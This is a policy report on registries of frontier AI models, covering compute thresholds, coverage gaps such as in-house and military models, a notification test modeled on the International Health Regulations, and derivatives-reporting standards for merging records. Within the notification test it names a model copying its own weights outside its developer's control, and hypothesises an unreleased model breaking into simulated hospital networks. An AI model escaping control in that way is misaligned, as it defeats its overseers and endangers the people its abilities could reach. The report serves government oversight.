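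The largest training run on public record is also old. Epoch AI still lists it as Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, although training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would by now have finished a run about ten times as large. Growth may have slowed for a while, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argued in 2025, when an Epoch analyst expected no new run of 10²⁷ operations before 2027. Developers may instead have done such runs without publishing the figures, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

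Forecasts give a better idea of what a registry should prepare for. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the world's total AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result from trends in investment, chip prices and the number of models released each year.

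| Count | Date it describes | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, list of models | Mid-2025 | 33, and 22 uncertain | 2, one of them speculative |
| CSIS, from Epoch data | May 2026 | About 18 | 3 |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | End of 2026 | 77 (range 51–119) | 24 (range 12–38) |
| Epoch AI, forecast | Start of 2027 | Not given here | About 30 (range 10–80) |

Both forecasts date from spring 2025 and cover only models that the public eventually hears about. They also count training runs rather than releases. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so the two count as one model. A registry that counted every release as a separate model would have a much longer list.

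In all the forecasts, a fixed threshold catches more models every year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶. They also tested a moving threshold, which catches any model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. It would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, few enough for a small office to read about properly. But to set it, officials need to know the size of the largest run, which developers have stopped publishing. Two countries with different information would also set different thresholds, making their registries harder to combine.

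### Where compute is a poor guide

The $500 million revenue test in California and New York is a fair guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork, but not to what it has trained. A start-up can pay for a very large training run with investors' money before it has customers, and a state-funded laboratory may never have customers. The test is also based on the previous year's revenue, so a company whose sales pass $500 million in February stays below the threshold until the following January. CSIS concluded from public compute estimates that in practice only xAI and OpenAI would qualify under the American thresholds. The companies know their own figures, so New York's register could well be longer when the January deadline arrives.

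The EU can make up for a bad threshold by designating a model below it, but only if the Commission already knows enough about the model to suspect it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes this problem as circular. To show that a model falls under the law, regulators need facts about its compute, abilities and use, but they often cannot demand those facts until they have shown that the law applies. Designation therefore works badly for a small model that nobody outside the company has seen, although it works well for one that is already famous.

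Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it picks up much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. If a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the large model and 3 × 10²⁴ to train the small one, a law that counts only the small model's training will miss it at either threshold. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. According to CSIS, legislators probably added the clause because of DeepSeek-R1 and dropped it because other techniques could produce small, powerful models just as well. CSIS calls R1 a distilled model, while Epoch AI treats it as a version of V3 with further training, so lawyers could have argued over whether the clause covered R1.

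A Michigan bill uses spending thresholds rather than naming a technique. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer had spent over $100 million on such models in the past year. It would catch cheap models from rich laboratories, which are the most likely to have a strong model to distil, but miss a cheap model from a newcomer that had distilled another developer's model.

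Compute thresholds worked best while developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. GPT-5 broke with that pattern in 2025. According to Transformer, it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had found that later training in step-by-step reasoning gave comparable gains for far less money. California's threshold, like New York's, includes this later training, as the legal commentary in 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out. Counting it helps, but a method that needs less compute can still produce the same capability below the threshold.

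Some abilities appear only when a model is in use. A developer can let the model work longer on each problem, connect it to tools, or run many copies together. None of this adds to training compute, so it can't push a model over the threshold, however much more the model can do. The EU's Code of Practice treats extra computing power at the time of use and access to new tools as reasons to update a Model Report, but these updates only help keep the records of already registered models accurate.

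### How coverage adds up

If five registries each recorded 40 percent of all frontier models, and a model's presence in one had no bearing on its presence in another, each registry would miss a given model with a probability of 0.6. All five would miss it with a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so together they would hold about 92 percent of the models. The strongest argument for having many small registries is that they can cover most models together even if each covers fewer than half.

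Real registries are not independent. Suppose that 30 percent of models trigger no registry's duty, perhaps because their developers never release them. Each of the five registries still records 40 percent of all models, but these now come entirely from the other 70 percent, so each registry records four-sevenths of that group and misses three-sevenths. The probability that all five miss a given model in that group is (3/7)⁵, or about 0.014, so total coverage is 0.7 × (1 − 0.014), or about 69 percent. In general, coverage is *r* × (1 − (1 − *c*/*r*)ⁿ), where *r* is the share of models that can trigger a duty, *c* is the share of all models that each registry records and *n* is the number of registries. Coverage can never exceed *r*.

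| Registries, each recording 40% | Fully independent | 30% of models trigger no duty | Identical lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 57% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 69% | 40% |
| 10 | 99% | Just under 70% | 40% |

In the independent case, a sixth registry would add about three percentage points. With the shared gap, it would add about half a point, and adding more registries of the same kind could never bring the total above 70 percent. If one government instead changed its law to cover a third of the models in that gap, and its registry recorded them all, coverage would rise by ten points.

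### Estimating what two lists both miss

With two lists, officials can estimate the total number of frontier models the way ecologists count the fish in a lake. The ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. When they fish again, the proportion of marked fish in the new catch suggests what proportion of the lake's fish they caught the first time.

Suppose one registry lists 20 models and another lists 15, and 12 models appear on both. The first registry has 12 of the second's 15, or 80 percent. If it also has 80 percent of all models, the total is 20 / 0.8 = 25. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap gives the same result: 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The two lists together contain 23 different models, so an estimated two models are missing from both.

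This estimate only works if every model has some chance of appearing on each list. If developers also use ten models in-house that neither law covers, the lists still have 20 and 15 entries with 12 in common, and the estimate is still 25, but the true total is now 35. Officials would believe the lists covered 92 percent of the models when they covered 66 percent. A milder form of the problem arises because developers and regulators pay most attention to famous models. Famous models tend to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

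Other errors push the estimate up. If officials fail to match some entries for the same model and find only ten matches, the estimate rises to 30. The error is even larger when two registries cover separate markets, because their lists would barely overlap even if each were complete. If the same two lists shared only one entry, the estimate would be 300 models. Comparing the EU's notifications with China's filings could easily produce a similar result. The method is more useful when the registries have similar scope and officials match entries carefully, but they should still treat the estimate as a minimum.

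### The gaps that registries share

In-house models are probably the largest group that no registry covers well. Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and a federal bill, and concluded that regulators have no independent way to learn which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. Unlike a released model, an in-house model has no customers, reviewers or competitors to talk about it, only the developer's employees, and the developer has little reason to draw attention to it.

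The EU's AI Act does not count a model as general-purpose AI while its developer uses it only for research, development or prototyping before market release, as 虎嗅网 explains. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing and not meant for release, so it is uncertain whether the Act's duties applied to them. Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly. They argue that a company that connects a model to tools and to its own infrastructure has built an AI system and put it into service for its own use, and that recital 97 then treats the model as if it were on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives arguments on both sides and calls the question open. Even under the broad reading, signatories of the Code have to provide the detailed Model Report only when a model goes on the market.

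The American state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" in-house, but neither California nor New York defines the word. A model can gradually go from a few experiments to writing most of the company's code, with no clear day when extensive use began. By then, the company may also have fine-tuned it into several versions with different tools and permissions. Illinois names development itself as a trigger, according to 虎嗅网, though its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

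The number of such models is unknown, but the developers clearly have enough computing power to train many. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had computing power equal to more than a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is enough to train dozens of models the size of GPT-4 at once, and GPT-4 took about twice the compute of the EU threshold. The companies use much of this capacity to serve customers and run small experiments, so it does not show that dozens of hidden models exist. But the public evidence does not rule out a hidden share as large as the 30 percent assumed above.

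Military models are missing for a different reason. The AI Act excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and China's filing requirement covers only services offered to the public. If an army adapts a commercial model, the original may be on a register while the adapted version is not. A model that a defence ministry trains for itself would probably not be on any register. More registries will not change this, because each government will want the same exception for its own forces.

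A registry can also miss a model that is never sold in its country. The EU's rules, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026), cover anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Kumar and Manning warn that neither EU nor US rules would apply to a model trained and offered only elsewhere, for example in China. China's own list would include many of those models, so a federation could fill much of this gap if China were a member, but not if it included only Western governments.

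Open-weight models make the gap more serious, because people can use them in countries where the developer sells nothing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks, about six to seven months behind the best closed models. A government that registers only the models that companies sell in its market could have no entry for such a model, even if half of its software industry were using it.

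### What one more small country adds

In a small country that buys frontier AI but doesn't develop it, a registration duty would mostly produce entries the EU already has, because a developer that sells to a market of five million people will nearly always sell to the EU's 450 million as well. The exceptions are countries that buy from developers who stay out of the EU, though China's register may list those developers' models. A demanding registration form could also drive developers away, since they would lose little by leaving a small market.

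A country that hosts large data centres can contribute more, because it can attach a duty to the training run itself, which covers even models that are never sold. Few countries host such data centres. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI, and Epoch AI estimates that five American companies hold about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. But these companies keep some of it abroad, and a small country with one of their largest sites could see training runs far out of proportion to its size. The developer can, however, move its next run elsewhere. The host will also learn little if it asks only the data centre's operator, who may know the customer and the amount of computing but not what the model can do.

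The developer's home country is in the strongest position, because it can require the company to list all its models, wherever it trained or sold them. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 1 each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", and the count credits a country if even one of a model's authors works at an institution there. Still, the counts show that a new registry would be much more valuable in some countries than in others. A federal American registry that included in-house models could add more coverage than fifty registries in countries that only buy AI. A registry in a small country with one serious developer might add one or two models, but nobody else might be able to see them.

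A registry costs about the same whether it finds ten new models or none, because it needs a secure database, a legal team and people who understand the entries either way. If, for illustration, this costs $1 million a year, a home country that records two otherwise invisible models pays $500,000 for each, which is trivial next to the cost of training them. A country that is only a market would spend the same $1 million duplicating the EU's entries. McKernon and colleagues kept the burden on developers low by asking mainly for information they already have, but every extra registry still means another filing and another store of secrets to protect.

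Besides coverage, a registry gives a country officials who can interpret an entry, a legal right to question its suppliers, and something to trade for other governments' information. The country would also still have its own records if the EU weakened its rules. But a small market can get most of these benefits more cheaply by accepting the EU's filing, asking for a copy, and paying two or three people who can read it. New registration duties make more sense for hosts and home countries, provided the duty begins at training or internal use rather than at sale.

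## Deciding what must be reported urgently: the example of disease surveillance

A registry that developers update twice a year is good enough for counting models, but it is too slow for warnings. If a developer discovers in March that its model can break into hospital networks, other governments need to know that month. But if they get an urgent message about every improvement, they will soon stop reading the messages. Governments need a rule that separates urgent findings from the rest, and health officials have used one since 2007.

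### From a clinic to a global alert

Under the International Health Regulations, governments must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about health events that could cross borders. The current version followed the SARS epidemic of 2003 and took effect in June 2007. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the text with its latest changes.

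Each state has a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The focal point gathers information from clinics, ports and ministries and sends urgent messages to its counterpart at WHO. It doesn't forward everything, because the state first assesses each event with a decision chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza always goes to WHO. For cholera, Ebola, yellow fever and some other diseases, officials have to answer four questions:

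- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?

If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment and then keep sending laboratory results, case numbers and other details. Otherwise, officials reassess when they know more. They must ask the same questions about any other event of potential international concern, even if nobody knows the cause. The Regulations can therefore apply to a disease that did not exist when governments wrote them. A compute threshold can't cover a small model that turns out to have a dangerous ability.

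When a state notifies WHO of an event, the Director-General decides separately whether it is a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting the state and a committee of experts. Until the Director-General declares an emergency, WHO generally may not share the state's report with other governments, unless WHO has confirmed international spread or the state clearly cannot contain the disease. A government can therefore report early without immediately alerting its trading partners.

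WHO can also act without a notification, by asking a state to verify a news story or a doctor's message. The state then has 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has. If it refuses WHO's offer to help assess the risk and the danger is great enough, WHO should tell other governments what it knows. When travellers or goods bring other states evidence of a foreign outbreak, those states must report it too, within 24 hours where practicable. WHO may well therefore learn of an outbreak from a journalist or another state even if the government concerned hides it.

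### The 2024 amendments

Governments amended the Regulations in 2024, after the Covid-19 pandemic, and the changes took effect for most states on September 19, 2025. Annex 2 now mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, a description that would have fitted the first Covid-19 cases. The amendments also changed "may" to "should" in the provision on keeping WHO advised when a state lacks the information to answer the four questions. Each state must now have a national authority to coordinate the work at home. The amendments also added a "pandemic emergency" above the existing emergency level, for a communicable disease that threatens to spread widely, overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and that calls for rapid joint action.

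States that did not opt out within ten months accepted the changes automatically, which is much faster than waiting for each parliament to ratify them. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, reports that the United States rejected the amendments and is not bound by them, and that a few other governments also refused, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty. Governments now work with different versions of the same reporting rules. A federation of AI registries with the same opt-out could update its core fields quickly, but its members' entries would gradually become less comparable.

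### Counting cases and listening for events

Health officials use two kinds of surveillance. In routine reporting, doctors and laboratories count cases that meet the set definition of a disease, such as measles, and send the totals to the health ministry. This works well for tracking known diseases over time. In event-based surveillance, analysts look for reports of anything unusual, such as a local newspaper story about unexplained deaths, and then check whether the reports are true.

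Much of this second kind of work relies on informal networks. ProMED, run by the International Society for Infectious Diseases, publishes reports from local observers, media and officials after an expert moderator reviews them. The Canadian government's GPHIN sorts online news from around the world, and HealthMap does the same, mostly automatically. WHO leads a similar system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources.

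*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) tested how much the unofficial sources add. The team searched ProMED's archive to find who first publicized each of 398 outbreaks that WHO had listed between 1996 and 2009. In the 266 cases with usable dates, unofficial sources were first 39 percent of the time. They published a median of 23 days after the outbreak began, compared with 33 days for governments, but the difference was not statistically significant and nearly disappeared after adjustment for region and period. The data are therefore better evidence that unofficial sources find outbreaks governments have not yet announced than that they are faster in general.

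*Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks associated with country transparency?* compared the two channels on the same events, which is a cleaner test. Across 322 reports from 2003 to 2009, ProMED published about four days before WHO on average, but the gap varied widely, and in one case WHO published 37 days earlier.

Rumours are only useful if somebody can check them quickly. Of the events that Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, detected in 2020, it verified 22 percent with an official source within 24 hours. By 2022 the share was 71 percent, although the number of events had doubled, according to *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC*.

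The AI registries now in force depend almost entirely on routine reporting. Their closest equivalent to ProMED is the press, which in November published employees' accounts of powerful unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. No registry law gives an international body the right to ask the developer's home government about such a story and expect an answer the next day.

### How long outbreaks go unnoticed

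*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan and colleagues, PNAS, 2010) is the best-known study of reporting delays. It used 281 outbreaks from WHO's Disease Outbreak News between 1996 and 2009, and estimated when each began, when someone discovered it and when the public first heard about it. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication. Both delays shrank by roughly 6 to 7 percent a year over the period.

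*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the sample to 347 outbreaks. Over the whole period, the median time to discovery was 20 days. The public still heard after 32 days, and WHO published its own report after 49. Discovery took 5 days in the Western Pacific and 27 in Africa.

For anyone designing a reporting law, the most useful result is the comparison of outbreaks before and after the Regulations took effect in June 2007. Discovery was significantly faster afterwards, but public communication was not. When Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other dividing years, they found the largest improvement with 2005, two years before the Regulations took effect. The Regulations may have helped, but SARS and the spread of the internet explain the improvement at least as plausibly.

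Studies since then mostly cover single regions or countries. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) examined 296 selected outbreaks from 2017 to 2019 and found that detection became faster over those years while notification became slower. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire sent to health ministries about outbreaks in the same region in 2024. For the 83 outbreaks reported, the median time was 4 days to detection and less than a day from detection to notification. Only 40 percent met the target of detection in under three days, while 73 percent met the one-day target for notification.

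Moussana and colleagues counted an outbreak as detected when the first patient reached a health facility, whether or not anyone there recognised the disease, so these four days do not mean that detection is now five times as fast as in the older studies. "Notification" meant telling the national authorities, not WHO. The ministries also supplied their own dates, and no one outside audited them.

Many countries now measure themselves against the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven more to complete the first response. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response in Thailand* notes that WHO has included the target in its current programme of work. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* reports that past events in five countries took a median of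 6 days for detection, 0 for notification and 8 for the first response, but only a minority of events met all three limits. In Cambodia, 88 percent of 58 events met the notification target and 62 percent met the detection target, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*.

In most of these studies, officials take longer to recognise an outbreak than to report it once they have recognised it. The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is an extreme recent example. The government declared it on May 15, 2026, but genetic sequencing later showed that it had begun in February, as Bagalwa and Banchereau (2026) reported in *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*. Health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid, and laboratories first tested for a more common type of Ebola. By November 17 there were 11,613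 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). A 24-hour reporting deadline could not have shortened the three-month delay, because it starts only when officials have assessed an event.

A deadline for reporting AI capabilities would have the same weakness. The long delay would be between a model becoming able to do something dangerous and somebody testing for it, and the deadline would never apply to a developer that ran no test. An urgent reporting duty therefore needs a testing schedule that includes tests during training and before wide internal use.

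### The price of reporting

South Africa reported a new variant of the Covid-19 virus to WHO on November 24, 2021, and its scientists presented the evidence in public the next day. WHO named the variant Omicron on November 26. By then Britain had announced a ban on flights from South Africa and several of its neighbours, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at genetic sequencing. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's report, so the country that identified the variant faced bans that some other countries with the variant did not.

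WHO can do little about this. Its emergency recommendations are non-binding, and the Regulations ask governments only to avoid "unnecessary interference" with traffic and trade, which is open to dispute. The problem came up again in June 2026, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026), when WHO's Director-General said that countries should reconsider their travel restrictions on Uganda because it was reporting its Ebola cases openly. He said the restrictions hurt the economy and did little to stop the disease.

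AI developers may likewise fear that a disclosure will lead to restrictions, especially after the US export controls on Mythos and Fable in June. WHO's practice of keeping early notifications confidential would reduce this risk in an AI federation, but only if its members also agreed not to restrict a model merely because its developer had filed a notice.

### Sharing samples in return for vaccines

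Some countries want a reward for sharing, as well as protection from the harm it can cause them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending avian influenza samples to WHO's laboratories because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The same dispute is now delaying the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025. The agreement cannot open for signature until governments settle an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex would set the terms on which countries share samples and genetic sequences and receive vaccines and other products in return.

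In May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, gave the negotiators another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two proposals under discussion in July, one from a group of African countries and one from the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories and legally binding contracts, but they differ on who should hold the samples and data, who may use them, and when a company's obligations would begin. By September, negotiators still had not agreed on what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Their latest commitment is to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027*, 2026).

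Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that the bargain gives countries that share pathogens little leverage, because a manufacturer can often get the same pathogen elsewhere and nobody can easily prove whose sample it used. Love would instead attach the obligation to the approval and sale of the finished product, where governments have more power over the company.

AI registries could use the same leverage, since even a small country can make urgent reporting a condition of selling in its market. For models that developers never sell, other governments would have to offer the developer's home government something in return for its warnings, perhaps reports of attacks on their own networks or the results of their own tests. They should keep negotiations over this exchange separate from the warning system as far as they can, because a warning will arrive late if governments must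 first agree on what to give in return.

### A notification test for AI capabilities

A test modeled on Annex 2 could start with a short list of findings that a developer must always report, such as a model copying its own weights to computers outside the developer's control. For any other finding, the developer would answer four questions and would have to report the finding if at least two of the answers were yes.

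Suppose that in Case A, a developer is using an unreleased model to write its own software. In a scheduled test, the model breaks into 14 of 20 simulated hospital networks without human help. The previous model broke into one, and staff had predicted that the new one would break into three or four. Hospitals in many countries use the same software as the simulated networks. In Case B, a company that sells its model worldwide releases an update that solves 91 percent of a set of university mathematics problems, up from 84 percent and in line with the company's forecast.

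| Annex 2 question | Version for an AI capability | Case A: hacking, in-house | Case B: mathematics, released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Could misuse or loss of control of this ability cause serious harm? | Yes | No |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Is it well beyond the developer's forecast or the abilities of registered models? | Yes | No |
| International spread? | Could people in other countries soon have it, through release, theft or imitation? | Unknown | Yes |
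| Travel or trade restrictions? | Would other governments need to act, for instance by patching software or restricting the model? | Yes | No |
| Result | Two positive answers require notification | Notify | Wait for the next registry update |

The developer in Case A would have 48 hours to answer the questions and another 24 to notify its national authority. The authority would then have 24 hours to pass the notice confidentially to the other members. If the test ended on Monday morning, the other governments would know by Friday morning. Under California's default schedule, the same finding might reach the state three months later, in a summary that need not name the model. The 48-hour limit has a precedent in the Regulations, which require states to be able to assess urgent reports within that time. Without this limit, a developer could put off notification indefinitely by never finishing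 its assessment.

Case B shows that the test can trigger a notification too easily. Any model on sale worldwide gets a "yes" on the third question, so one more "yes" is enough. If the mathematics score had surprised the company, it would have had to send an urgent notice about a harmless improvement. Requiring the first answer to be "yes" or "unknown" would fix this. "Unknown" should be a valid answer because developers cannot always measure what their models can do, as with Anthropic's Model 2. A developer that answered "unknown" to the first question, but had too few "yes" answers elsewhere to trigger a notification, would still have to consult the authority, as a state should consult WHO when it cannot complete Annex 2.

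The test would still depend on judgment. Two developers could disagree about what is serious, just as two health ministries can. Annex 2 deals with this by listing examples under each question. An AI version would need examples too, and officials would have to replace them often, because an ability that is unusual now may be ordinary within a year.

### Where the comparison with disease fails

A government that reports an outbreak can expect some help, perhaps experts, test kits or vaccines. It also has a strong reason to act, because its citizens are the first to fall ill. A developer whose model has a dangerous new ability may suffer no harm from it. The developer may even profit by keeping quiet, since a model that can find unknown software flaws gives its owner an advantage only until others learn which flaws to fix. An intelligence agency would value the same secret, so the developer's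 home government, whose focal point is responsible for warning other countries, may also want to hide the ability.

Developers sometimes publicise their models' dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But they choose when to announce them and which ones to mention, and an announcement can also serve as advertising.

Outbreaks are hard to hide because sick people go to clinics, cross borders and die. Even the Ebola outbreak that health workers missed for three months left genetic evidence that later let scientists work out when it began. The delay studies could measure how late health officials were because somebody eventually established when each outbreak had started. A model that can hack into hospital computers but has not done so leaves no victims to count, and outsiders cannot test it if the developer uses it only in-house. Nobody will know when most AI capabilities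 first appeared, so governments may never find out how slow their warning system is.

Warnings about AI can also do harm in a way that warnings about disease usually don't. If a report reveals that a certain method has produced a powerful hacking model, rivals learn what to try, whereas a report of Ebola does not make the virus spread faster. A notice should therefore describe what the model can do and what defences other countries need, but leave out how the developer achieved that ability.

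In other respects, AI is the easier case. The Regulations rely on nearly two hundred governments, many of them with weak health systems, and impose no fines on those that fail to report. An AI federation would need reports from only a few dozen companies, most of them rich and already subject to penalties and deadlines for reporting incidents under the existing laws.

WHO's right to ask for verification is probably the part most worth copying, because it doesn't depend on developers volunteering information. If a newspaper reported that a company had an unreleased model with an alarming new ability, the federation could ask the company's home government to confirm or deny it within 24 hours. The government could still lie or refuse, but a refusal would be on record and would give other members a reason to start their own precautions.

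## Making national reports add up: the example of financial reporting

A government can act on a warning about one dangerous model without seeing any other country's records. But to count the world's frontier models, officials have to combine records that registries collected in different ways. Financial regulators have worked on the same problem since the 2008 financial crisis. Nearly all the large economies now collect the financial records, but regulators still struggle to combine them.

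### Derivatives reports after 2009

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a company defaults. Banks make many of these contracts privately, or "over the counter", instead of trading them on an exchange. In 2008 neither regulators nor banks could see how much each bank stood to lose if another failed, and this uncertainty made the panic worse. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that all over-the-counter contracts of this kind should be reported to trade repositories, databases that hold trade records for regulators.

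The leaders didn't ask for a single repository, and countries set up their own. By September 2014, 25 were in operation or announced, in 11 jurisdictions, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2014), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20. Its consultation draft from that February, the *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014), explains why the databases did not add up to a global view. Some countries required both parties to a trade to report it, and others only one. Deadlines ranged from the same day to thirty days later. Some forms had fields for the contract's market value and the collateral behind it, and others did not.

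Even routine events were recorded differently across databases. After a trade, a clearing house often steps between the two parties, so that each deals with the clearing house instead of the other. Some countries recorded this as a change to the existing trade, while others recorded the end of one trade and the start of new ones, so the same event added to the number of reports in some countries but not in others. The FSB concluded that even when every country had reporting rules in force, no authority would have a global view without some joint mechanism.

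### One trade counted twice

Suppose Bank A in one country and Bank B in another agree to swap interest payments on $100 million. Bank A reports the swap to its local repository under the code A-7731, and Bank B reports it to another repository as 0092-K. An official who combines the two databases finds two swaps, on a total of $200 million.

To correct the total, the official has to know which records describe the same trade. Halving it would not work, because some trades are reported only once. If Bank B also has a $50 million swap with a customer at home and reports it once, the combined databases show $250 million. Half of that is $125 million, but the true figure is $150 million.

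If the records name the parties, the official can find likely duplicates by matching parties, terms, date and time, and accept a few mistakes. If the repositories have removed the names, the FSB draft says there is no solution, because two similar records could just as well be two separate trades. Replacing each name with a code helps only if all the repositories use the same code for the same bank. Once a repository has added its trades into a total, nobody can remove the duplicates, because the total doesn't show which trades went into it.

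The same thing can happen with an AI model. Suppose a developer trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and registers it in two countries, under its product name in one and an internal build number in the other.

| | First country's record | Second country's record | Simple sum | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | A-7731, $100 million | 0092-K, $100 million | 2 swaps, $200 million | 1 swap, $100 million |
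| AI model | "K-2 Large", 2 × 10²⁶ operations | "build 0926", 2 × 10²⁶ operations | 2 models, 4 × 10²⁶ operations | 1 model, 2 × 10²⁶ operations |

With only a few dozen developers, officials could catch most of these duplicates by hand, as long as they can see the developers' names and the dates. Duplicates would be harder to spot if one country's compute figure includes fine-tuning and the other's doesn't, because the two entries would look like two versions of a model.

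Anonymised statistics, like the incident figures that New York plans to publish, are a bigger problem because readers cannot tell whether two reports count the same incident. If New York reported six incidents in a year and another state reported five, the combined total could be anything from six to eleven. Governments that want joint totals should match the individual records before removing the names.

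### Shared codes for firms, trades and products

The final FSB study compared three ways of combining the data: a central database, a central index that finds records in the local databases (a form of federation), and leaving each authority to collect raw data for itself. It found the first two "highly preferable" to the third, which was the only one that existed. But it also found that none would work well without common codes and definitions. The derivatives industry's trade association, ISDA (2014), likewise wanted a global code for each trade, whichever option regulators chose.

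Regulators built four standards, and it took them well over a decade:

| Standard | What it identifies or defines | Form | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) | A firm | 20 characters | G20 support in 2011; 2.8 million active codes by July 2025 |
| Unique Transaction Identifier (UTI) | A single trade | Up to 52 characters | Guidance in February 2017; international standard in August 2020 |
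| Unique Product Identifier (UPI) | A type of contract | 12 characters | Guidance in September 2017; first required in January 2024 |
| Critical Data Elements | The other important fields | More than 100 definitions and formats | Guidance in April 2018; version 4 in December 2025 |

The transaction code is the one that prevents double counting. According to the ROC, the international committee that oversees all four standards, the code starts with the LEI of the firm that generated it, followed by characters the firm assigns to the trade. Both parties use that code in their reports, and the trade keeps it until it ends. In the example above, both repositories would hold the swap under the same code, so the official would delete one copy. If a later event replaces the trade with a new one, the new trade gets its own code and should be traceable to the old one. AI models would need similar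 codes and a similar rule for deciding when an update counts as a new model.

The product code came last. Its issuer planned to launch it on October 16, 2023, according to WatersTechnology's *What firms should know ahead of the DSB's UPI launch*. A-Team Insight's *Firms in the US prepare to meet compliance date for UPI* lists the starting dates for using the code in reports: January 2024 in the United States, April in the EU, September in Britain, October in Australia and Singapore, and April 2025 in Japan. Japan's starting date was more than fifteen years after the G20's promise.

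Countries keep their own reporting rules under this arrangement. The ROC's 84 member authorities, from more than 50 countries, agree on the shared definitions (ROC, 2025). Each country then writes these into its own reporting form and can add other fields. Canada's securities regulators, for instance, took most of the definitions in their reporting manual from version 4 (CSA, 2026).

The delay was expensive because firms had to convert old records to the new format. When the EU changed its reporting rules in 2024, some 12 million open positions needed updating, according to Cappitech's *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats*. AI registries hold few entries so far, so agreeing on common codes now would cost very little. It will cost more in five years, when each country will also have officials used to its own form and software built for it.

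### Good records that regulators cannot share

By 2022, 23 of the FSB's 24 member jurisdictions had full reporting requirements in force, according to The Trade's *G20 OTC derivatives reforms stall in filling remaining gaps*. The FSB's latest progress report, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), calls the derivatives reforms "largely complete" but says that regulators have made less progress in using the data than in other parts of the reform. According to the review, legal barriers limit the exchange of records, especially between jurisdictions.

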